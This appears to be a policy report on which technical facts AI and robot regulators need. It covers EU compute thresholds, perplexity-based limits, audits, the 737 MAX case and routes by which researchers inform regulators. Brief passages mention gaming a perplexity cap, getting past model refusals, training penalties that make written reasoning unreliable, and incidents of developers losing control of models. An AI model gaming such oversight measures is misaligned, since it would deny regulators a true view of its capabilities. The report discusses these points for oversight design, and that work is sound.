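Whether the extra 20% counts depends on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For the upper threshold, providers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to parameter updates. The guidelines mention pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. They do not mention reinforcement learning, but it fits the general rule because it updates the parameters and makes the model more capable.

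Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, many of which earn no reward. The compute for these failed attempts probably counts too, because a developer that generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic data and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. Providers can leave out the compute for training a reward model, for evaluations and for failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. They can also leave out the compute that went into the teacher model in distillation, so a distilled model may be very capable and still fall below the threshold. The guidelines do not specify whether running the reward model to score answers counts, so a provider close to the 10²⁵ threshold should say whether it included that compute.

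Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, a larger error than the 20% in the example. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ could therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵. Near the threshold, officials will learn more from the assumptions the provider must document than from the second digit of its estimate.

They can also check the figure against the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

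The number of operations used in training can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 50% use, 10,000 of them would take about 21 days, or roughly 210,000 chip-days, to perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The AI Office can request the number of chip-days through the documentation form. If a provider reported twice as many, the office could ask what the other 210,000 were used for.

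A provider has to estimate its training compute before the main pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It also has to keep counting compute after release, because its own later training adds to the same model's total. An update with a lot of reinforcement learning could push a model over the threshold months after release.

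At that point more technical details matter. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute, and the European Commission strongly advises it to support this with information such as training techniques, data processing and the number of parameters, alongside test results or forecasts. The provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests.

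### The one-third rule, and a missing number

A company that modifies the example model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose a robot maker trains this model on 10,000 hours of recorded movements, about as much robot data as Physical Intelligence used for π0. At 1,000 tokens per second of recording, that is 36 billion tokens. Training on them twice takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 7.2 × 10¹⁰, or about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP. This is less than 2% of the threshold, so the robot maker does not become a provider.

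But the robot maker may not know the original compute, since the documentation form does not give it to downstream providers. If the robot maker can't reasonably know or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for all others. The example model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is not classified as having systemic risk, so its threshold becomes about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The same work by the robot maker now exceeds the threshold.

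Whether the robot maker takes on a provider's duties therefore depends on one number that the model's developer already has. Those duties would cover only the modification, but they would still include a copyright policy and a summary of the data. An adviser to a robot maker should suggest that the company ask the developer for the number, which seems to qualify as information the company needs to meet its obligations. An adviser to the Commission could suggest adding the number to the downstream column of the form, perhaps as a range.

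The lower threshold also depended heavily on the choice of example models. The European Commission raised it from its first proposal because academic groups and non-profits had trained several of the original reference models for research, and the Commission judged these unrepresentative of the models the law is meant to cover.

### Regulating the use, the developer or the model

Compute thresholds attach duties to a model. A law can also attach duties to a use, as the machinery rules do, or to a developer. This choice affects which details a regulator needs.

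The case for regulating uses is that the same model may be harmless in a recipe app and dangerous in a robot that carries boiling water. Officials can then ask about the robot's speed, its force and the people nearby, and largely ignore how much computation training took. However, a hundred robot makers may each have to discover a fault that the model's developer could have corrected once. Rules on use also come late for dangers such as cyberattacks, because attackers do not seek approval before using a model.

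Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that rules on the most advanced AI should apply to companies, such as those that spend heavily on AI research. A company's practices affect all its models, including those it uses only internally, and officials can measure spending more easily than a model's ability. But a small company with an efficient method could build a dangerous model and escape the rules.

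California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines two of these approaches. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The example model falls far outside the law's scope. The statute expressly counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward the compute threshold, so it is less open to dispute than the EU guidelines.

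SB 53 requires much less information about how a model works than the EU form does. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must publish its intended uses, a summary of the risk assessment and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They don't have to describe the training process or report how much compute they used. California officials can therefore learn what a company promised and concluded, but may lack the technical facts to judge whether its conclusions are sound.

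For robots, regulators have to rely mainly on rules about use, because a robot running a weak model can still crush a hand. The EU's test for general-purpose models also fits robots poorly. A vision-language-action model that outputs only movements doesn't generate language, images or video, so it does not meet the guidelines' criterion for a general-purpose model, however much compute it took to train. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that can do a wide range of tasks, but none of their examples involve robots. Whether the developer of a robot's control model owes the AI Office any documentation may therefore depend on whether the model can also produce text.

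### Would perplexity be a better measure?

The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested an alternative. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity comes directly from the pretraining loss L:

perplexity = e^L

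A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick from five equally likely ones, so lower is better. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He published OpenAI's figures even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

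Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in December with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was also lead author on the 2020 paper that the Commission cites for the formula 6 × P × D. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

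There is good evidence that perplexity misses much of the improvement in models' capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that when perplexity stays the same, the scores of open-weight reasoning models rise 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would carry over exactly, since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything it doesn't restrict.

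Developers could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it was. They still think a limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and would include it in a larger scheme.

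Pachocki himself notes that companies are hard to compare. One reason is that a model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its perplexity per token is higher even if it is just as good. A regulator could have every company test its model on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters. The regulator would then have to keep that text out of the training data.

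Neither compute nor perplexity captures every improvement in a model. A better training method lowers perplexity without using more compute, so a compute threshold does not reflect the improvement. Reinforcement learning improves a model without changing its pretraining perplexity, though the EU's compute count does include the operations it uses. For now, no EU duty depends on perplexity, and the documentation form has no field for it. Perplexity would be more useful to the Commission when it reconsiders the 10²⁵ threshold, because figures from several companies would show how much ability a given amount of compute now produces.

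### Letting an auditor read the details

A regulator can also leave the details to an outside auditor and rely on the auditor's conclusion. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

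The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and has an independent board committee oversee all this. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline to finish.

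An auditor inside the company could see far more than an official reading a 400-word summary. But under the accord the auditor reports to the board committee, and the commitments are voluntary, so a government that wants to rely on an audit would have to ask the company for the result. It would need to know which version the auditor examined, what the auditor could see, which controls failed and whether the company has corrected them, because a bare statement that the controls are adequate would not help it decide anything.

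The EU has the legal power to demand technical facts. California gets risk summaries with little technical support, and the accord gives the best access, but to someone who doesn't have to report to the government. The EU's approach is the most useful of these to a regulator, provided the regulator can hire or consult experts to interpret the facts.

### The detail that the aviation regulator lacked

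The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when one decisive detail does not reach the right official. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which automatically moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. Originally, MCAS was designed to work only in high-speed manoeuvres that passenger flights hardly ever make, and it could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.

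In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. A faulty reading from a single sensor could then activate MCAS during an ordinary take-off. In a 2020 report, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that Boeing had not given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approve the level of pilot training told the investigators that they did not.

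The training staff had agreed to leave MCAS out of their report on the aircraft, and it was also missing from pilots' manuals. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training staff about the change. Only one of the two pilots stood trial, and a jury later acquitted him.

Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, from September 2020, describes another fact that Boeing did not pass on. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing also had a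 financial reason to keep training requirements low, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

The missing detail would have fitted into one sentence: MCAS now works at low speed and can move the tail four times as far. It passes the test for relevance because the training staff had left MCAS out, understanding that pilots would almost never encounter it. More documents would not have solved the problem, since the FAA already had plenty and some of its own employees knew about the change. An adviser should therefore find out who makes each decision, tell that person directly and write again if the facts change. A manufacturer that raises a robot arm's speed limit after an inspection should do the same.

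Knowing the relevant details does not guarantee that a regulator will make a good decision. After the first crash, the FAA knew how MCAS worked and issued an emergency instruction to pilots. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

### What belongs in a confidential channel

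Regulators may need details that the public should not have. Some are trade secrets that competitors could use, such as the exact mixture of training data, the reinforcement-learning recipe or a precise compute figure. A company that expects a leak will disclose as little as possible.

Some technical details would help people misuse a model or robot, such as a working method for getting past the model's refusals, a way to take control of the robot remotely, or the exact list of terms that a data filter removes. Unpublished test questions also need protection, to keep them out of training data.

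EU law provides for such a channel. Officials who receive information from the documentation form must respect trade secrets and protect the information against cyberattack. The *Transparency Chapter* also encourages companies to consider publishing all or part of that information. Under SB 53, publication is the default, but developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is a good model because outsiders can see that something was removed and ask about it.

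Confidentiality prevents independent researchers from seeing and correcting errors. An adviser can reduce this problem by separating the finding from the method. For example, it is safe to publish that testers got past a model's refusals in 12 of 50 attempts, even when publishing the wording of those attempts would be unsafe. The adviser can also disclose a security flaw once the maker has fixed it. Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's perplexity figures suggests that companies can sometimes reveal more than they usually do.

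The people who live or work near a robot should always learn what can stop it, what it cannot detect and who can change its software. These facts are not trade secrets merely because they may embarrass a company. If a scanner cannot detect a crawling child, parents need to know at once, even if the maker does not yet have a fix.

### A one-page brief on an invented robot

Larder is an imaginary household robot with one arm on a wheeled base. Its maker wants to test it in 200 homes, and a national authority must decide whether to allow the trial. A researcher's brief could look like the one below. It leaves out the optimiser, parameter count and training compute because knowing them would not change the decision.

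> This brief covers the proposed home trial of the robot Larder, which the authority can permit as proposed, permit only in homes without small children, or delay until there are further tests. The robot's arm stopped reliably for an adult-sized hand at worktop height, but nobody has tested whether it stops for a child on the floor. A language model in a data centre plans each job, and a second model, on the robot, turns camera images into arm movements. A laser scanner with fixed code stops the arm when something comes within 30 centimetres, even if both models fail. Fixed code also limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second, at which it stops within about 4 centimetres. If the network fails, the arm stops, keeps its grip and waits. Testers put a dummy hand in the arm's path 12,000 times in 40 kitchens, and the arm stopped every time. Because results from the same kitchen tend to be alike,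 the tests show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 130, with 95% confidence, and that figure depends on an estimate of how alike the results are. The scanner's beam is 60 centimetres above the floor, so it may miss a crawling child, and there were no tests with knives or hot liquids. All results apply to the versions tested in October 2026, but the robot's maker can replace the movement model, and the planning model's developer can replace that model without telling the maker. If the arm stopped in 3,000 out of 3,000 trials with a child-sized dummy, spread over at least 300 homes, that would support including families with small children. A collision that the scanner missed would be a reason to pause the trial. A confidential annex describes a way to take control of the robot over a home network, which the maker has not yet fixed, and lists the sources of the robot's training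 recordings. The maker lent the author two robots and paid no fee, and the author's laboratory receives free computing time from the planning model's developer.

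## By what routes does researchers' evidence reach regulators, and does it change anything?

A brief like the one on Larder is useful only if it reaches an official who still has a decision to make. A researcher can send evidence in writing, speak at a hearing, or join an expert panel or standards committee. Some work for the regulator on secondment, meaning their employer lends them to it for a limited time.

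### What each route can change

| Route | What it can change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | The wording of a draft, and in the United States the record a court may later review | During the comment period, usually a few weeks or months |
| Testimony | Which problems officials or legislators take seriously | At a hearing, usually before the text is final |
| Expert panel | The advice an authority gets about a model, a test or a risk | Throughout the panel's term, including after a rule is in force |
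| Standards committee | The test methods and limits that engineers use to show compliance | While the committee drafts, often over several years |
| Secondment | First drafts, the questions in an information request, and how colleagues read the answers | Throughout the posting |

Written comments are the easiest route to use, and the easiest to study because they leave a public record. A US agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, and respond to the significant ones in the final rule (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). Courts used to treat a missing response as one sign that a rule was badly reasoned, but Levin (2025) notes that about a decade ago the Supreme Court began to describe responding as a procedural duty in itself. A researcher who submits solid data can therefore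 expect a response, though the agency may disagree.

Agencies do not always invite public comment before issuing a rule. Minovi and Choiniere (2025) found in *Access Denied* that six US science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of the second Trump administration and skipped public comment for 182 of them. The law allows narrow exceptions, so the count does not show how many of these rules were unlawful. Still, a researcher who waits for a formal invitation to comment may never get one.

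Testimony tends to favour people with technical credentials. *Regulatory scripting*, a study of advisory meetings on medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that researchers, companies and officials spoke with more authority than patients, who had little speaking time and few exchanges with the panel. A researcher who testifies about a care robot should probably report what the residents noticed as well as what the sensors recorded, since the residents may not get to testify themselves.

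Standards committees and secondments take much more of a researcher's time than written comments, but they let the researcher influence details before they are nearly settled. A committee member can argue about how many kitchens a robot test must include. Before the AI Office sends a developer a request for information, someone on secondment there could add a question about whether any training penalty applied to the model's written reasoning. Companies can pay staff to attend committee meetings for years, which few universities do.

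### What people cite when they comment on AI policy

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence that commenters give US agencies about AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 40 dockets (public files, each on one proposed rule or request for information) from 10 federal agencies. Each docket had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments, of which the researchers kept 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and compared its results with 101 comments that they had marked up by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and about a fifth of what it extracted was wrong.

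Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment had nearly ten, or 2.4 times as many. Civil society organisations had 2.3 times as many citations as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, trade associations 1.7 times and individuals 0.6 times.

The difference was much larger for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the business rate (95% interval 4.6 to 14.6). Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at 3.3 times the business rate and government sources at 2.3 times. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies write informally and their associations make the legal case.

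Preprints, papers made public before peer review, accounted for 41.9% of the citations to research articles. All types of commenter used them at similar rates once the researchers adjusted for comment length and differences between organisations. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 had later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and some of the rest may be too recent to have done so. AI changes so quickly that an agency that ignored preprints would often have no evidence about current models. Commenters can help by pointing out which claims depend on work that has not been peer-reviewed.

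More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 organisations made 54.8% of all the self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Of the research articles that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. Preprints made up 64% of the research that businesses cited from their own staff, against 39% for universities, but the business figure comes from only 117 citations. Self-citation is not necessarily a fault, because a laboratory may have run the only test of a particular robot.

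Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about three quarters of the total, so their findings describe long, formal submissions. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the excluded comments. Most were probably uninformative, but the cutoff would also have excluded a one-page letter from a technician who had watched a robot's scanner miss a child. The study also cannot show whether the cited sources influenced regulators, because it did not examine why commenters cited them or what officials did with them, and many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule.

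### Does evidence change the text?

Officials say they want evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne, in which 115 former regulators from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Such recollections are weaker evidence of influence than a change in a rule. The survey also comes from a field where the law often requires data on toxicity and exposure, and where laboratories have agreed ways to measure them. An AI regulator given a robot's success rate may first need help to decide what it measures.

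*How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health* (Meyer, Boxer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systematic reviews policymakers use in environmental health often keep only about 5% of the papers they find. The rest fail to meet inclusion criteria that academics often know nothing about. The paper advises researchers to ask agencies, before designing a study, which data they need. In AI, a researcher planning to test a robot could first ask the regulator how many trials it would want and whether it would accept results from simulation.

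Alexander Love compared agencies' citations of comments with changes to the binding text in 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Tran and colleagues report that about two thirds of the citations came with no change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that citing a comment helps an agency defend its rule in court while keeping its own policy. The same pattern probably holds for binding US rules on AI in vehicles or medical devices, because agencies have the same legal duty to respond to comments on them. It applies less well to requests for information, which have no binding text to change, or to the European Commission, which does not have the same duty to answer each significant comment.

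Larger datasets now let researchers study individual requirements within a rule. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies, and used language models to match commenters' claims with the relevant provisions. When agencies modified a provision, they adopted the wording of 10.8% of the matched comments and the substance of another 11.8% in their own words. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%.

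Those percentages cover only provisions that changed, so they don't measure a commenter's chance of success. Agencies modified about 12,000 provisions and left about 80,000 as they were. Similar wording also doesn't prove that a comment caused a change, since the commenter and the agency may have taken a phrase from the same report.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, come closer to testing whether comments make a difference. They studied 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings and followed each legal obligation, such as a deadline or an emission limit, from proposal to final rule. Agency staff revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. But when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The agency may revise controversial rules more. Most revisions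 fell on obligations that no commenter had addressed, but this share may be overstated. More than half of EPA comments consist only of an attachment, and Fan and Yao read only a sample of the attachments, so an obligation addressed only in an unread attachment would count as unaddressed.

The type of request matters too. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that, on rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, but much less often when the request was for a different policy. A researcher who asks the Commission to specify whether running a reward model counts towards training compute therefore has a better chance than one who asks it to abandon compute thresholds. There is also some evidence that the quality of a comment matters more than the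 commenter's rank. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was no more responsive to powerful members of Congress than to others, but did respond more to better comments.

None of these studies assigned evidence to officials at random, so none can establish what the evidence caused. In a field experiment published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. In a separate experiment, mayors changed their beliefs when they learned the results of studies, and they valued large studies more than small ones.

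This is good evidence that research can change policy, but the policy was easy to adopt. A letter is cheap, a mayor can order one without consulting many people, and few voters object to it as strongly as a robot maker objects to an outside assessment. The effect on a contested AI rule would probably be smaller. The result applies better to decisions that one official can make easily, such as adding a question to an information request.

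Researchers short of time may want a language model to write their comments. When Spangher and colleagues tested models on this task, only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched those in real comments. The models criticised proposals in general terms, cited few sources and had no experience to draw on. Most of them agreed most often with government commenters and least often with labour unions, so they would be relatively likely to omit a point like the one European unions made about the forklift. At least seven US agencies already use AI tools to help analyse comments, so a commenter should put the main finding and its evidence where both officials and summarising software will easily find them.

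### Information capture

A company can gain influence over a regulator by flooding it with technical information or by controlling what it learns. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture", referring mainly to flooding. Suppose five developers each file 400 pages on a draft rule for robot testing, and one official can check ten pages an hour. The official would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to check these filings before reading anything from a university.

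Flooding an agency with comments is more effective because the agency has a duty to respond, and may lose in court if it overlooks a significant point. Data and studies in the public record can also support a later legal challenge, as *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) explains. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites earlier research which found that organised interests tend to submit massive comments that seem intended for "packing the record" before litigation, while individuals mostly send mass comments with little new information. Organised interests also have extensive influence before the formal comment period starts.

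The argument that AI companies can capture regulators in this way begins with the companies knowing more than regulators do, partly because of their data and computing power. They also fund academic research and sponsor academic events, so they can affect which studies exist before anyone writes a comment. Controlling information may serve them better than flooding regulators with it. For example, nobody outside Google could have known that a penalty had reached its model's written reasoning until Google disclosed it.

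A company has not necessarily captured a regulator just because it supplied a lot of information or because a rule suits it. The regulator may have needed the information, and the company may have been right about the rule.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. Companies' comments cite less research than other people's, which is evidence against a simple version of the idea, in which companies win by overwhelming agencies with research. Self-citation is concentrated in 38 organisations of several kinds, which suggests that the risk lies with particular organisations more than with industry as a whole.

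The study does little to rule out the stronger versions of the argument, such as information capture. Information capture depends on the volume of material submitted, and the study compares comments of equal length, which removes much of the difference in volume. In its statistical model, doubling a comment's length multiplies the expected number of citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would contain about as many citations. Businesses also filed 709 of the comments, more than any other group.

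Counting citations is also a poor way to measure how much technical information an agency receives. A company can submit ten pages of its own unpublished test results, which nobody else can check, without citing anything. The researchers excluded appended reports, and they do not know what the cited websites contained, although some were probably companies' technical reports. An article that a company paid for counts as university evidence when a university cites it. The study does not cover private meetings or lobbying.

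A better test would compare what companies told an agency with what they knew. Researchers can rarely make that comparison without a court case or a whistleblower, but a regulator with the power to demand documents can. An agency could also ask all commenters to state their main technical claims on one page and say who paid for the evidence. That would make flooding the agency with information less effective, though it would not reveal what a company had left out.

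### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU has a route that does not depend on who has time to write comments. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They can warn the AI Office about systemic risks, advise it on which models to classify as risky and how to evaluate them, and help national authorities with inspections. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works.

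The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal, reasoned warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. A simple majority of members, at least 31 of 60, must approve it. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, require changes or close the alert. The Office can also ask for more information before the two weeks start. This process may be too slow for open-weight models. With Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12-day gap, even an alert sent on the first day might have come too late to affect publication.

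Members can also ask for information that a developer has not made public, for example if they suspect that it trained its model in a way that makes the model's written reasoning unreliable. The member in charge of the task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office weighs the need for the information against the protection of the developer's trade secrets, and it can refuse if it gives reasons. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the developer.

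Only the rapporteur and the members appointed to help, normally two, may then see the answer, and only for a limited time. When the panel votes on an alert, most members may therefore have to rely on these colleagues' account of the main evidence. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it makes the choice of these colleagues very important. The Commission appoints them in consultation with the panel's chair.

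Researchers outside the panel can reach it through hearings. If at least three members want one, the chair may ask the secretariat to arrange it, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded. An engineer who has found a fault shared by several models could suggest a hearing to a member.

The panel, the EU's main group of independent AI experts, may be less help with robots. A national authority can request the panel's support only for work under the AI Act, and most of that Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. An authority that inspects a warehouse robot under the Machinery Regulation may be unable to consult the panel unless its question concerns the general-purpose model inside the robot. The Commission could correct this when it writes the delegated acts for machinery.

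### What independence costs

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rule on contracts leaves room for judgement, because an evaluator who signs an access agreement to test a company's model has a contract with that company, and somebody has to decide whether it could affect the evaluator's independence.

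This protects the panel from the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it excludes the people who know most about how companies train models now. Most members work in universities. The power to request information only partly makes up for the missing expertise, because a member has to suspect a problem before asking about it, and someone who has never worked on a large training run may not know what to ask.

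The rule applies only to current ties, so the panel can include people who used to work for developers, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who were both at OpenAI. Their knowledge of how such companies work is valuable, but their knowledge of particular training methods quickly becomes outdated. The Commission has also given industry representatives seats on a separate Advisory Forum, alongside academics, civil society and standards bodies, so officials can hear from company staff without giving them a vote on alerts. This seems sensible, provided the panel also questions those staff at hearings.

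In return for access, members give up some of their freedom to speak. They must keep information of that kind confidential if they learn it through the panel, while an outside researcher who finds the same fault independently can publish it. Pay is another weak point. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative, even though this work is the most likely to tell the Office something it did not ask about.

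It is too early to judge what the panel has changed. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions a special meeting on 9 October about self-improving AI, how well people can monitor models, and incidents in which developers lost control of models. The page lists no alerts or opinions. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but the regulation does not expressly require it to publish alerts. The panel could therefore have sent an alert without the public knowing.

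## How should researchers convey uncertainty, and may they argue for a policy?

Researchers who advise a regulator know some things well and only suspect others, and most also have an opinion about what the regulator should do. An official who cannot tell these apart may mistake a guess or a preference for an established finding. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from climate scientists and earthquake experts, because they have faced it longer than AI researchers.

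### Four roles for an expert

Suppose an authority asks whether household humanoids should need outside certification before sale. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke summarises the four roles for experts from his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, and each role leads to a different answer.

A pure scientist does research and does not want to engage with policy. This person would publish a paper on how humanoids fall and leave certification to others. Pielke doubts the role really exists, because funders expect research to be useful.

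A science arbiter answers questions that scientific methods can settle. The arbiter might tell the authority that a laboratory can measure how safely a humanoid kneels when someone presses the stop button, but that no affordable test can show that the robot's learned person detector almost never fails. The arbiter would not say whether the authority should require certification.

An issue advocate tries to narrow the choices, often to one. One advocate might call for certifying home robots because families don't fence them off and toddlers can't read warning labels. Another might oppose certification because its cost would delay robots that could help disabled people at home.

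An honest broker clarifies or expands the range of policy options without recommending one. For humanoid robots, the options might include assessment by the manufacturer, outside assessment of only the parts that stop the robot, outside assessment of the whole machine, and a limited release with mandatory accident reports. The broker would also say what each option costs and which accidents it would probably miss.

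Pielke warns against a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who presents a preference as if it were a scientific result, such as "The science shows that humanoids need outside certification." In Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript* (2023), he explains that such claims usually leave out a condition. Scientists can show that governments would have to halve emissions by 2030 to have a certain chance of meeting a temperature target that politicians chose, but not that they should. An honest version of the robot claim would be, "If you want someone other than the seller to check the robot's learned safety functions, you need outside certification."

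A researcher's right role depends partly on what people disagree about. In his book, Pielke imagines a group in a hall who hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to survive, so information about its path will largely settle what they do. If the same people had to decide whether to allow abortion, no amount of information would make them agree. Certifying humanoids resembles both cases. Nobody wants a robot to fall on a child, and engineers can measure how often one falls. But people will disagree about how much delay and expense a smaller risk is worth, and a researcher has no special authority on that.

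### Objections to the scheme

In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a 2008 review of Pielke's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Bruce Smith calls the honest broker a unicorn because nobody in Washington is free of interests and values. Pielke accepts that one person can rarely play the role. He describes the four roles as ideal types, or simplified models, and says that committees do arbitration and brokering best. But Smith points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, is such a committee, and Pielke's book accuses it of stealth advocacy. A committee probably helps only if its members have different interests and values, so a panel of engineers who all want more robots in homes would not be an honest broker.

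Smith also recalls asking two congressional staff directors, a Republican and a Democrat, where they most often turned for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist, who answered quickly, presented both sides fairly and would lose their trust by misleading them. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that officials can get useful advice from an advocate if they know whom the advocate works for and expect to deal with them again.

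In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, a review for American Scientist, Sheila Jasanoff (2008) objects that the line between facts and values moves as knowledge grows, and that collecting information already involves values. For example, a laboratory that tests humanoids only with adult-sized dummies has chosen whom to protect before it reports any results. Pielke also rejects the idea that experts can set their values aside, so their views are closer than she implies. Jasanoff wants advisers to act as honest brokers of scientific alternatives, which means disclosing the limits of what they know.

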